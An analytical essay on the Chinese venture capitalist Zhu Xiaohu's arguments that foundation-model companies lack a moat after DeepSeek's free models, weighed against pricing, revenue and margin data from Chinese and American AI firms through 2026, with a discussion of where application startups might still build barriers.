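# Zhu Xiaohu on open-source AI after DeepSeek and whether model companies can keep an advantage

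## Zhu Xiaohu's position before DeepSeek's breakthrough

Zhu Xiaohu, who uses the name Allen Zhu in English, is a Chinese venture capitalist and a managing partner of GSR Ventures, which invests in technology startups. He became known for early investments in consumer internet businesses. Since 2023 he has also been known for refusing to fund startups that train large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He had doubted model companies for almost two years when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong, free models around the start of 2025. He argued that such models would ruin companies that charge for access to their own.

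A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which people can build many products. Training one produces an enormous set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, usually through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model at a price that depends on the amount of text. An open-source model, as Zhu uses the phrase, is one whose weights anyone may download and run, even if the training data and code stay private, though many programmers would require more than that before calling it open. An application company builds a product on top of a model, whoever trained it. A moat is a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers or profits, and much of Zhu's case rests on the claim that model companies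 don't have one.

### Career and method

Zhu studied telecommunications at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and international economics at Fudan, worked for the consultancy McKinsey and co-founded the software company eBaoTech before he joined GSR. According to his speaker biography in Caixin's *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024*, he led the Series A rounds (usually a startup's first large fundraising) of the ride-hailing company Didi and the food-delivery company Ele.me. His Milken Institute biography adds the bike-sharing company ofo. He was also an early investor in Xiaohongshu, a social and shopping app.

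Before investing heavily, Zhu puts in a small amount to find out whether a product meets a real need and whether customers will pay for it. According to DoNews' *朱啸虎错在哪儿？* (2026), a column on what he got wrong about AI, his first cheques to Ele.me and Xiaohongshu were only US$250,000 each. He invested in Didi after its founder, Cheng Wei, told him that 20,000 rides a day would be enough to make a profit. Didi later burned a great deal of cash, but only after large companies entered the market. That experience probably matters here, because he returned to the same worry in his later comments on AI, that a small company's finances may be sound only until a giant enters its market.

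He wanted to treat AI the same way. He thought one or two million yuan should be enough to learn whether a product had users and could earn money.

### What he said in 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Zhu told a conference that it was too powerful to be good for startups. According to Jiang in *Amid China’s AI investment fever, a debate on whether start-ups can make*, he reasoned that ChatGPT might be a curse for AI startups because it could outperform many of the functions they already offered. Chinese media turned this into a headline that founders should give up their funding fantasies for two or three years.

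The March remark is an odd starting point for someone who would later tell founders to build applications, because a new model that can do a product's job threatens the company that makes the product. By itself, the remark has little to do with whether a startup should train a model.

In June 2023 Fu Sheng, chief executive of the internet company Cheetah Mobile, reposted a report of Zhu's comments. Fu wrote that half of Silicon Valley's startups were building around ChatGPT, yet Chinese investors could still be so "fearlessly ignorant", in Jiang's translation. The two men then argued on social media. Fu thought Zhu was underestimating the opportunity for new companies, while Zhu thought startups should not train general-purpose models.

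These positions are closer than their tone suggests. A startup that builds around ChatGPT is mostly an application company, and Zhu was already funding application companies. He made this point himself in a later post, where he warned against blind faith in general models. The post also described him as China's most active early-stage investor in "vertical" generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or other content for one industry or task.

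Chinese firms were nevertheless racing to build their own models, because the country's content rules made ChatGPT unlikely to become available there. Jiang cites a government research agency's count of at least 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters by May 2023. Baichuan, StepFun, Moonshot AI and 01.AI all started around the time of the quarrel, as did DeepSeek, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in July 2023.

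By early 2024, more than 200 Chinese language models were on the market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms’ AI*. Zhu indicated that he had not invested in any of the mainland companies behind them during 2023. He said he believed in "applications and those that can commercialise immediately". He attributed other funds' bets on several model developers at once to a "fear of missing out".

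In 2024 Zhu told reporters that no independent large-model company would exist in five years, that is, by 2029. Wen, reporting for Sina Technology from that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, put the forecast to Yan Junjie, founder of the model company MiniMax. Yan called it "indeed a big challenge" and expected only five large-model companies to remain worldwide, though he didn't know how many would be Chinese. His reasoning resembled Zhu's. In the shift to mobile, he said, the older internet companies had kept about 60% of the market's value and newcomers had taken 40%, and in AI the split might be as lopsided as nine to one. Still, a tenth of a very large market could support an independent company or two, so Yan's numbers don't support Zhu's forecast that none would remain.

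Zhu's other forecast concerned the "six tigers", China's leading model startups: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. He said their best outcome was to be sold to a big technology firm, but he didn't think such sales would be easy. In remarks to Jiemian News that the trade site yfchuhai repeats, he said a startup would struggle to prove it had any ability that a large firm lacked, especially in technical staff, because no engineer believes he is worse than another.

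01.AI soon gave Zhu a partial example. Around the start of 2025, it announced a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, amid reports that Alibaba had made job offers to the team that trained 01.AI's models. A person familiar with the matter doubted that 01.AI had sold the whole team, because Alibaba's own models were already solid and such a purchase would be hard to justify. Zhu had given much the same reason. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that the largest models were now a job for companies like Alibaba and that working with them was the way to survive.

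### His reasons

DoNews quotes a complaint from Zhu that contains most of his case against the model companies. He said they had no use case and no data, and he asked what they were worth and why they were so expensive from the very start. He also worried about getting his money out again.

Without a use case, a model startup sells general ability, and somebody else turns it into a product people pay for. The South China Morning Post reported that Zhu called Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, "excellent technologists", but that neither had made clear to him how the business would earn money.

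His complaint about data explains why he expected the big firms to win. He gave his reasoning much later, in *对话朱啸虎*, a Tencent News interview with 饶 (2026). He said that once nobody has a technical edge, companies compete again on who owns the place where users start, who can win customers cheaply and who holds their past data. Tencent and Alibaba had all three in 2023, while a new model company had clever people and a lead that might last months.

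The high valuations of foundation-model companies were a particular problem for Zhu's method of starting with a small test investment. 01.AI raised money in 2023 at a valuation of about US$1 billion, so one of his US$250,000 first cheques would have bought 0.025% of the company, too little to matter. His early robotics deals were made at much lower valuations. DoNews reports that 600,000 yuan bought 0.3% of the robot maker Galaxea and 3.2 million yuan bought about 1.6% of another, Noetix. Both figures imply a valuation near 200 million yuan, or somewhat under US$30 million, which is low enough for a small test investment to buy a stake that could matter.

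Zhu's last objection was that he couldn't see how investors in a large-model company would exit, meaning turn their shares into cash through a sale or stock-market listing. He had talked with Wang Xiaochuan but didn't continue the conversation for this reason. He also didn't pursue Light Years Beyond, the AI startup of Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan whom he had known for years. Wang Huiwen stopped competing in AI within the year.

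Price and exit are reasons for GSR not to invest, but they don't show that model companies will fail. A company can do very well and still be a poor fit for a fund that prefers to start with $250,000. The forecast that no independent companies will remain by 2029 covers the whole industry, so it has to rest on the other two objections and the assumption that technical leads don't last.

Some people in Chinese AI thought this way of judging was the problem. Lu Zhiwu, an AI professor at Renmin University who advised a startup, complained that investors always asked him how he would make money and beat Big Tech. David Liu, of the private equity firm Capital O, said that investing in advanced technology takes an open mind and some belief in the technology. DoNews argued in 2026 that a ride-hailing app can show demand after spending very little, but a foundation model needs heavy research spending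 before anyone can gauge demand, and by then the cheap shares may be gone. This seems right to me, but it doesn't help an investor choose which of 200 models to back.

This describes the mismatch well, though it doesn't tell an investor which of 200 models to back.

By his own account, Zhu was heavily invested in applications, so advice to build applications suited his portfolio. GSR also held shares in Recurrent AI (some translations call it Circular Intelligence), the company Yang Zhilin had started before Moonshot, but it didn't invest in Moonshot. Passing on Moonshot despite this link to Yang, one of the founders he doubted in public, suggests that Zhu's doubts were sincere, but it also left him with no share in Moonshot's success if he turned out to be wrong.

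### Liang Wenfeng's reply

In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model, which cost about one yuan per million tokens to run (a token is a word or part of one), roughly a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. That July a Chinese business publication asked Liang in an interview what he thought of people who believe in the market, such as Zhu.

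Liang's answer circulates in two different English versions. In The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), he says that Zhu's logic suits ventures after short-term profit, while the American companies with the most enduring profits grew out of long-term research. In the fuller translation, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang first concedes that Zhu "is logically consistent", then says that his style of play is better suited to companies that make money fast. The China Academy's version of the question also includes a parenthesis saying that Zhu dismisses AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do) as impractical. ChinaTalk's version has no such line, so the interviewer may not have said this to Liang.

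Liang sounds less opposed to Zhu when his concession is included. He accepts that Zhu's reasoning is coherent but denies that it applies to a company like DeepSeek. His evidence for this is weak, because America's most profitable technology companies are the survivors of a far larger group that also spent years on hard research. An investor in 2024 had to choose without knowing which companies would survive. Liang himself expected only "two or three" of the other six model startups to survive.

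Later in the interview he made a better point, that using the commercial logic of the internet era to discuss AI's future profits was like judging the young Tencent by the standards of General Electric or Coca-Cola. This directly challenges Zhu's method, which came from Didi and Ele.me.

Zhu and Liang partly agreed about whether a model company can keep a lasting advantage. Liang said that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. Zhu's argument depends on this premise. But Liang thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, with its accumulated know-how and habit of inventing things, and he pointed out that copying takes time and money even when there are no secrets. He could also be patient because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything. DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, so there were no shares for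 sale and Zhu's objections about price and exit didn't apply.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024, and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download the weights of both.

In its openly celebratory introduction to the Liang interview, The China Academy says R1 matched OpenAI's best performance at a thirtieth of the API price and cost US$6 million to build. The cost figure needs care because DeepSeek's technical report on V3 estimated about US$5.6 million for the computing time of that model's main training alone, excluding earlier research and experiments. ChinaTalk cites chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which would cost far more than US$6 million.

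Investors still had good reason to be surprised, because many had assumed that a leading model needed a budget only a few American companies could raise and that Chinese firms would lag behind. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI, lost close to US$600 billion in market value. Those who had watched V2 set off a price war eight months earlier had less reason to be surprised.

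The news partly supported Zhu's view and partly challenged it. A rival had caught up with one of OpenAI's best models and released the result for free, which was a strong example of a model company lacking a moat. But that rival, DeepSeek, was a Chinese model startup that had put research ahead of finding a use case, and early in 2025 Zhu said it had almost made him believe in AGI.

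## Why he thought free open models would ruin sellers of closed ones

On 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after R1 came out, Zhu argued in a podcast interview with Zhang Xiaojun that open models were overtaking closed ones, and that this was bad for OpenAI's prospects. Ten days earlier, *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning with DeepSeek* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) had described similar worries among American investors. Those investors had already spent heavily on AI, while Zhu had mostly stayed out, so the conclusion was more comfortable for him.

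At the end of March, Zhu told the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, that he had expected AI to divide as smartphones did, into a closed system like iOS and an open one like Android. Apple keeps iOS for its own phones, which it sells at a premium. Google lets other manufacturers use Android for free and makes money from Android's users through search, advertising and the app store. A closed company can do very well in such a market. But Zhu thought DeepSeek was more open than Android because it wasn't seeking revenue or users.

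If DeepSeek didn't want the users, another company could take them, and Zhu named Tencent, the owner of WeChat, as the main beneficiary. According to TMTPOST's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025), he said that DeepSeek had put its ecosystem ahead of making money, which let partners like Tencent adopt its models quickly. By mid-February, Tencent was already testing DeepSeek alongside its own reasoning model (Lin, *China's Tencent says its trialling own AI reasoning model alongside DeepSeek*, 2025).

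Liang Wenfeng has since half confirmed Zhu's description of DeepSeek. In a 2026 meeting with investors, which 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* records, he said the company hadn't tried to hold on to the crowd of users who arrived around Chinese New Year in 2025, or to make money from them. He also said it had been doing business all along. (The record is a leak. A copy on the financial site 格隆汇 carries a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.)

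The phone comparison is also less alarming for OpenAI than Zhu made it sound. Free Android didn't ruin Apple, which sells phones. It did far more damage to Microsoft's phone business, which charged manufacturers a fee for Windows Phone, dropped the fee for small devices in 2014 and later gave up. By analogy, the companies in danger are those that sell access to a model rather than a product built on it. OpenAI sells such access, but it also has ChatGPT, a consumer product, and in 2026 Zhu told Rao that consumer companies end up making the big money because their users don't care much about price.

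### From good free models to low prices

The argument has four steps:

1. Open models come close to closed ones in quality.
2. Customers can switch models cheaply.
3. The price therefore falls towards the cost of running a model.
4. A company whose only asset is its model then has little left to charge for.

Events since early 2025 have mostly supported Zhu's view on quality. By mid-2026 Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 was close behind the closed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on core measures, according to 钛媒体's *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax*. In July Moonshot released the open Kimi K3, which DoNews called the first open model to beat the closed flagships across the board. Liang was more modest, giving the investors several estimates of how far China trailed the United States, from six months to two years, and blaming the gap on computing power. The strongest models on sale at the end of 2026 are still closed.

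A gap of a few months matters more for some jobs than for others. 李 (2026), in *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*, quotes the Peking University researcher Zhang Youyu, who said that OpenAI and Anthropic hold the valuable work, which involves complex reasoning. Chinese models mostly get jobs such as collecting web pages and processing information in bulk, where customers care about cost. A model from last winter may be good enough for those jobs.

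Business spending is probably a better guide than benchmarks. 李 reports estimates from Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Open models' share of the tokens that businesses use has risen from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending has fallen from 6% to 4%, leaving closed sellers with 96%. By these figures, a token from a closed model used to cost about 1.9 times as much as one from an open model, and now costs about 5.6 times as much.

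Businesses have kept most of their spending on closed models even though they could apparently save more than 80% per token by switching to open ones, which weakens Zhu's argument. That figure comes from an average across different kinds of work, so it doesn't show what a customer would save on the same job. But if open models were good enough for nearly everything, closed sellers should find it hard to keep that much of the market at that price.

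Switching can be easy. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company had started using Alibaba's open Qwen model, which he described as good, fast and cheap (Ang, 2025, *中国注重AI开源“扩散”,或比美国追求“完美”的路线更具优势*). The model company 01.AI also switched, and by March 2025 it was building its platform for businesses on DeepSeek. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, compared DeepSeek to the Windows kernel and his own product to the rest of the operating system. With open weights, a customer can also change supplier and keep the same model, because several companies may host it.

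But easy switching also helps a seller with a better, more expensive model. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and called it the best open model in the world for coding. A month later, Kimi K3 beat it in several outside tests. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅) took this as a sign that Zhipu's revenue was fragile, since business customers can leave easily. But K3's output price was more than four times GLM-5.2's, so customers who switched to K3 were paying more.

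Prices have both risen and fallen. Among the cuts, Alibaba's cloud business lowered some of its prices by as much as 97% in the 2024 price war, according to DW. In June 2026 MiniMax permanently halved the API price of its new M3 model a week after launch. JPMorgan then cut its target for MiniMax's shares from HK$1,100 to HK$400, according to 华尔街见闻's *4100亿跌到1000亿，MiniMax怎么了？* (2026). DeepSeek also cut prices on 10 September, when it released V4.1 Flash, according to 钛媒体's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代*.

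In the same year, though, Zhipu raised its API prices three times. Its average price roughly doubled while token use grew more than 40-fold, according to 虎嗅's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026). DeepSeek raised some prices to 3–12 times their old level, with no visible drop in usage.

Zhu's explanation is that Zhipu and DeepSeek didn't want to raise prices but had too little computing power to meet demand. This is plausible, and it shows that the four steps assume, without saying so, that a cheap rival has enough machines to serve the customers it attracts. While every seller is short of machines, the price can stay well above running cost even if the models are interchangeable. DeepSeek's statements fit this explanation. In spring 2026 it said that a shortage of advanced chips was limiting its V4-Pro model, and that the price would fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived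 in volume later in the year, according to a May report by 虎嗅.

A general shortage doesn't explain why Moonshot could charge four times as much as Zhipu, which presumably reflects the quality of K3. Still, the shortage makes the price rises weaker evidence of pricing power. Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University told 李 that rising use after a price increase isn't the same as pricing power. The test, he said, is whether customers keep paying that price once competition is tougher and computing power is easier to get.

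### Losing every customer overnight

By September 2026 Zhu had shifted his criticism from closed models to the API business in general. He told 饶 that the business had a fatal risk, because a rival with an equally good model at 10% or even 5% of the price could take all of a company's customers overnight. He expected APIs to earn margins of 10% to 20% in the long run, like water or electricity. He put Anthropic's margins at 60% to 70% and said they couldn't last once computing power was plentiful.

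Suppose a company charges 100 for a certain amount of text and spends 40 running the model. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, is 60%. If competition pushes the margin down to 20%, the price falls to 50, because 40 is 80% of 50. At a 10% margin, the price is about 44. So at Zhu's long-run margins, prices fall by about half if costs don't change.

Gross profit falls much further, from 60 to somewhere between 4 and 10. The company would have to sell roughly 6 to 14 times as much to earn the same gross profit. Zhipu's token use grew by more than that in eight months, though such growth would seem out of reach in most industries. Zhu said the business could be large even at gross margins of 10% to 20%, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may take over whole office processes.

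A rival that charges 10 is a much bigger problem. The company has to cut its costs from 40 to 10, a fourfold reduction, to match that price and break even. If the rival charges 5, the company needs an eightfold reduction.

Zhu compares model companies to water companies but also says their customers can leave overnight, and the two ideas don't fit well. A water company can count on a steady margin partly because no competitor can quickly start supplying the same houses. If API customers really can leave overnight, the surviving sellers can earn steady margins of 10% to 20% only if their costs are similar, and in that case none of them can afford to charge a tenth of what the others do.

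Fourfold savings are possible, since Zhipu's cost of running its models fell by about 80% per token during 2026, according to 李. The same saving would cut the 40 in the example to 8, and the company could then match a price of 10 and keep a 20% margin, although its rivals' costs would be falling too.

Something close to the cheap rival Zhu described already existed in May 2026. In 虎嗅's price list, DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost 2 yuan per million output tokens, about 7% of the roughly 29 yuan Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Moonshot still kept its customers, and in Menlo's 2026 figures Kimi accounts for 61% of American businesses' spending on open models, compared with 15% for DeepSeek.

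Zhu could fairly reply that V4-Flash is a much smaller model and not as good, while his warning was about a rival with equal results. But his argument then depends mostly on a rival achieving equal results, which is hard while the more expensive company keeps releasing better models. The risk looks greater for a company that has stopped improving, or one whose models rank in the middle of the field. The programmer Simon Willison noted that by August an updated V4-Flash, at US$0.27 per million tokens of output, ranked ahead of MiniMax's larger M3 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

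Chinese companies' margins are mixed evidence for Zhu's view. Zhipu's API margin was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, up from slightly below zero a year earlier. MiniMax's margin for the whole company was 17.9%, according to 虎嗅. Both are near Zhu's range. But 虎嗅 puts the API margin of DeepSeek, the company best known for low prices, at 82.9%. If that is right, low running costs can give a model seller an advantage even when anyone can download its model.

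### Model companies that did well anyway

In 2024 Zhu predicted that no independent model company would be left by 2029. 钛媒体's *不到半年，MiniMax与智谱身价差6000亿港元了* reports that Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share, and that MiniMax listed a day later. On 23 September DoNews put Zhipu's market value at HK$360 billion (about US$46 billion) and MiniMax's at HK$100 billion (about US$13 billion). The valuation of Moonshot, which was still private, had risen from US$4.3 billion to US$35 billion since the start of the year.

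Early shareholders did very well, despite the worry that nobody could get out of these companies at a profit. DoNews cites a calculation that Meituan had made a 428% return on one of its investments in Zhipu by early September.

Share prices are poor evidence of a moat, though. By late September, Zhipu and MiniMax had each lost roughly three quarters of their peak value, which was HK$1.3 trillion for Zhipu and more than HK$410 billion for MiniMax. In July Zhipu's shares fell 28% in one day and 20% on the next trading day, then rose 37% the day after. Only 2.67% of the company's shares had traded freely in its first six months, according to 虎嗅, and this small float exaggerated the swings.

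Revenue is better evidence. By 虎嗅's count, annualised revenue at China's main model companies rose from about US$4 billion in December 2025 to almost US$13 billion in August 2026, so customers plainly want what they sell. But the two listed companies were still losing heavily. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu lost 2.07 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million, and MiniMax lost US$358 million on revenue of US$117 million.

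Zhipu and Moonshot are also weak evidence in defense of closed models, because both release open ones. Their growth fits Zhu's claim that open models would gain ground, but it fits the last step of his argument much less well, since customers still pay these companies to run models they give away.

DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run them without paying, so it earns nothing when a business installs one on its own machines. Liang called business customers the biggest source of income, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that they must be paying for the API. Many Chinese companies and government bodies connected to DeepSeek in 2025 because it was fashionable, but some stayed. Liang apparently gave a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of US dollars for this year's business revenue, and thought that with enough growth DeepSeek could soon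 make a net profit.

ChinaTalk also cites DeepSeek's February 2025 analysis of R1, in which the company calculated a daily API income of US$562,027 and a "545% profit margin". That percentage is profit relative to cost; as a share of revenue, the margin is about 84%. DeepSeek called the income theoretical because it had counted all use at R1's full price, although much of it was free or discounted.

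Liang told the investors that being open had not hurt DeepSeek and might even have helped. In his 2024 interview, which MR Online also carries, he had said that publishing work attracts talented people. He had an obvious reason to sound confident in front of investors, and his revenue figure was hypothetical. But his basic point seems right, because running a very large model takes expensive chips and skilled staff, and many businesses would rather pay the company that built it to run it.

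Liang and the other model companies are closer to Zhu's view than this may suggest. Liang said that China had too many companies building foundation models and that the number would shrink, as in the United States, where he counted perhaps three. Zhipu, which got 86.5% of its revenue from its API and related platform in the first half of 2026, has started selling monthly packages at 39 and 99 yuan. Moonshot sells memberships and sends engineers to work at customers' offices. Zhang Youyu expects API sales alone to stay under pressure for a long time.

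Anthropic is the hardest company for Zhu to explain, since it keeps its models closed and charges a lot for them. It has made a profit for two quarters in a row, according to a Financial Times report cited by DoNews, which knew of no other model company that had publicly reported a profit. Zhu argues that Anthropic's margins depend on a shortage of computing power. He may be right, but he didn't say when the shortage would end. More than a year and a half after R1, free models had taken a good deal of the cheap, high-volume work but had not ruined the most successful seller of closed models.

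## Why he told founders to build applications, and what protects an application

Although free models hurt companies that sell closed ones, they help companies that build products. Zhu had been steering founders towards applications since 2023, and DeepSeek made that advice cheaper to follow, because a startup could now download a model close to the best and pay only for the machines to run it. At the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2025, he said that startups training their own foundation models were wasting resources and should use open ones such as DeepSeek's, according to TMTPOST.

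He was right about the saving. *The Falling Cost of Building AI Applications*, a letter to developers on the education site DeepLearning.AI, explains it in much the same way. A few companies have spent billions of dollars on training and some have released their models' weights, so other developers can build a wide range of products very cheaply. But a startup's competitors can do this too, which makes it harder to say what would protect the startup.

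### American companies on Chinese models

Zhu was speaking to Chinese founders, but some of the best evidence that companies build on open models comes from American politicians who dislike the practice. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models, with a close look at Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for the news site The Record, that the chairmen think companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well.

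Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen with service providers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

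This supports Zhu's advice only in part. Airbnb and DoorDash were large businesses long before they used Qwen or similar models, and customers come to them for lodging and meals. A free model lowers their costs, but that is little evidence of whether a new company could build a business on one. Anysphere, which sells its adapted model under its own name, is closer to the founders Zhu was addressing. Airbnb fine-tuned one of the models it uses, meaning it trained the model a little further on its own material. So a rule against all training would be too strict, and Zhu's advice makes more sense as a warning against training a foundation model from scratch.

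The supply of free models may also shrink. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees' chairmen want an American alternative, so they have a reason to stress the risks of depending on Chinese models. Still, an application company that uses free models depends on someone else to keep funding new ones.

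### Shells and barriers

Zhu called AI applications "shell wrappers" in his March speech. In the Chinese industry, the phrase is usually an insult for a product that passes the user's request to another company's model and adds little. But Zhu was urging people to build AI applications, so he presumably meant that building on another company's model is nothing to be ashamed of, and that the maker must add something the model doesn't provide.

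He told founders to compete more on editing and delivery than on raw generation. If a company sells software that makes video advertisements, any competitor using the same model can generate a similar first clip. But the customer still needs to correct the product's colour, cut the clip to the right length for each platform and get it approved. A company that handles these steps well can charge for them.

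Zhu acknowledged that competitors can copy even this. He said AI applications have no moat of their own, and that "the real barriers must be built outside of AI itself". The barriers he listed were deep integration into a customer's workflow, proprietary hardware, intellectual property and specialised data. In an online post around the same time, he added that "dirty and labor-intensive work is the real moat".

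His example of a company making money from business customers was Recurrent AI, the GSR-backed firm that Yang Zhilin co-founded before Moonshot. Recurrent AI sells software that analyses conversations between salespeople and their customers. An insurer that uses a product like this has to connect it to its phone system and customer records, teach its staff to use it and agree on what counts as a good call. After a year, the software holds a record of which conversations led to sales. A rival with a slightly better language model would have to persuade the insurer to repeat much of that work, while Recurrent AI could switch to the better model.

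That is a plausible barrier, though Zhu's example doesn't prove it works. TMTPOST's account of the speech has no revenue or customer-retention figures for Recurrent AI, and GSR's stake gave Zhu a reason to praise the company. The record of Chinese business software is also discouraging. Hong Jing, founder of Gaocheng Capital, said in the debate after the speech that Chinese firms make up only 4% of the world's business-software companies worth more than US$10 billion.

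Labour-intensive work has another drawback as a moat. If each new customer needs people to install and maintain the product, costs grow with sales. Competitors may stay away partly because the business isn't very profitable.

### Why the same argument doesn't sink applications

It seems odd to reject model companies because they have no moat and then recommend applications that have none either. Zhu's best answer is that applications put less money at risk. A small first investment can test an application but not a foundation model, and an advantage that lasts a year may be enough to repay a small investment but not a very large one.

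He also thought applications were earning money early. In March 2025 he said that many Chinese AI startups had reported revenue growth of more than 10% a week and 20% a month over the previous six months. Presumably some companies were reporting one rate and some the other, since 10% a week is about 50% a month. Over a year, growth of 10% a week would multiply revenue roughly 140 times, while 20% a month would multiply it about nine times. Either rate is easier to reach from a tiny base. Zhu compared the moment to the early days of group buying, when Chinese websites competed to sell discounted restaurant meals and cinema tickets. That boom produced Meituan, but most of the other sites closed.

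Falling model prices also help application companies, because they pay for the models they use. If a company charges a customer 100 and pays 40 for the model, halving the model's price cuts that cost to 20 and raises the company's gross margin from 60% to 80%.

But a rival gets the same discount. It can cut its price to 80, still earn the 60 it earned before, and take the customer unless the first company matches the cut. Unless something else protects the first company, the customer ends up with the whole saving. So Zhu's argument against model companies also applies to a bare shell. An application company is better placed mainly because it has risked less money and is closer to the customer, where it can build the barriers he listed.

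Zhu has since shifted his emphasis to speed. In September 2026 he told 饶 that the application layer had no barriers in this wave, and that speed, execution and the growth curve would determine which companies won. Yet in the same interview he said that latecomers have the advantage throughout technology, because pioneers make the mistakes and followers can then catch up quickly and cheaply. He may have meant that a company can be late to a technology and still quick to win users. Even so, the latecomer's advantage is a problem for a startup that has only speed, because Tencent may follow it into the market.

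Two other Chinese investors, Liu Pengqi and Yan Qianhang of FreeS Fund, see data as a stronger barrier. They met the founders of between 350 and 500 projects in the first half of 2026, more than 70% of them in AI. In 虎嗅网's *峰瑞资本投资人复盘2026上半年AI行业* (2026), they argue that an agent startup can record how its users carry out their tasks and train the agent further on those records. In specialist fields, they say, this data doesn't flow back to foundation model companies, so it becomes the startup's core barrier.

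Open models make this easier, because a startup that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send its users' data to the model's maker. But Liu and Yan also describe Anthropic doing the same thing in coding, where real tasks improved its models, better models attracted more users, and those users supplied more data. So a startup's data protects it best in a field that the model companies haven't entered.

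### Office agents belong to the large firms

Zhu had worried since 2023 that stronger companies would take over what startups built. By September 2026 he had conceded what may be the biggest application market to large firms, telling 饶 that office agents, which write documents and analyse data for companies, would certainly belong to them. He said the market for AI in office work is much larger than the market for coding in the strict sense, which he valued at perhaps US$200–300 billion a year worldwide.

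An office agent needs information about who works with whom, what they have said to each other and what the company knows. In China, much of this information is already in three workplace chat systems: Tencent's WeCom, ByteDance's Feishu and Alibaba's DingTalk. Zhu argued that nobody would abandon such a system to get a better agent, so these three would compete over agents as they already do over chat, and a startup without its own chat system would have almost no chance.

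Tencent News published this interview, and the interviewer repeatedly brought up WorkBuddy, Tencent's own office agent, and asked Zhu how Tencent could improve it. GSR also pays for WorkBuddy and uses it to analyse its portfolio companies' monthly accounts. Zhu's claim that WorkBuddy is clearly ahead therefore deserves some caution. His general argument is more convincing, since it would also favour ByteDance and Alibaba. GSR's purchase is a small example of it, as Zhu said that adding WorkBuddy was natural because the firm already used WeCom.

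If the barriers lie outside the AI, the companies most likely to have them are those that had customers, data and distribution before the AI arrived. This is a serious problem for his earlier advice to founders. Zhu said that in 2025 everyone expected AI to replace software companies, but in 2026 their revenue, growth rates and profit margins were all rising. That supports his view of where the barriers are, but it isn't encouraging for a founder starting from nothing.

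Zhu thought a startup in this market would have to pick one of the three platforms and work for it. He suggested judging a platform by whether more than 100 of its partners each earn over 100 million yuan. He said the biggest problem with Chinese platforms today is that developers hardly make any money on them. A founder who took his advice would depend on a platform for customers and on another company for the model.

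His hopes for startups had been higher six months earlier. In March 2026, according to DoNews, he described OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running AI agents, as a new operating system for the AI era and told startups to enter through small openings around it. By September he was recalling how hard OpenClaw, nicknamed the "lobster" in China, had been to install, even for someone who had studied computing. He said it had proved that people wanted AI to carry out tasks, but that later products did this better and more safely, and he compared it with one of them, WorkBuddy.

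### Where he still saw room

In Zhu's view, startups have two main openings. One is a niche so specialized that a large firm can't or doesn't want to do the work. Recurrent AI might qualify, and so might some of GSR's robotics investments. DoNews mentions the warehouse-robot maker Nimble Robotics and a developer of underwater robots, both of which serve more specific customers than a maker of general-purpose humanoids would. The niche can't be too attractive, though, because a large firm may change its mind once a startup has shown that customers will pay.

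The other opening is consumer products. Zhu argued that investors had lost interest in them just as selling to businesses became fashionable, and that a market is usually near its peak when everyone agrees on it. He also said that almost all consumer AI applications worldwide now come from Chinese companies, because American venture capitalists haven't funded any for years. That is an exaggeration, and ChatGPT is the obvious exception. ChatGPT also shows that a consumer startup may have to compete with the company that makes its model. Consumers can also leave more easily than an insurer can, and Zhu didn't explain what would keep them.

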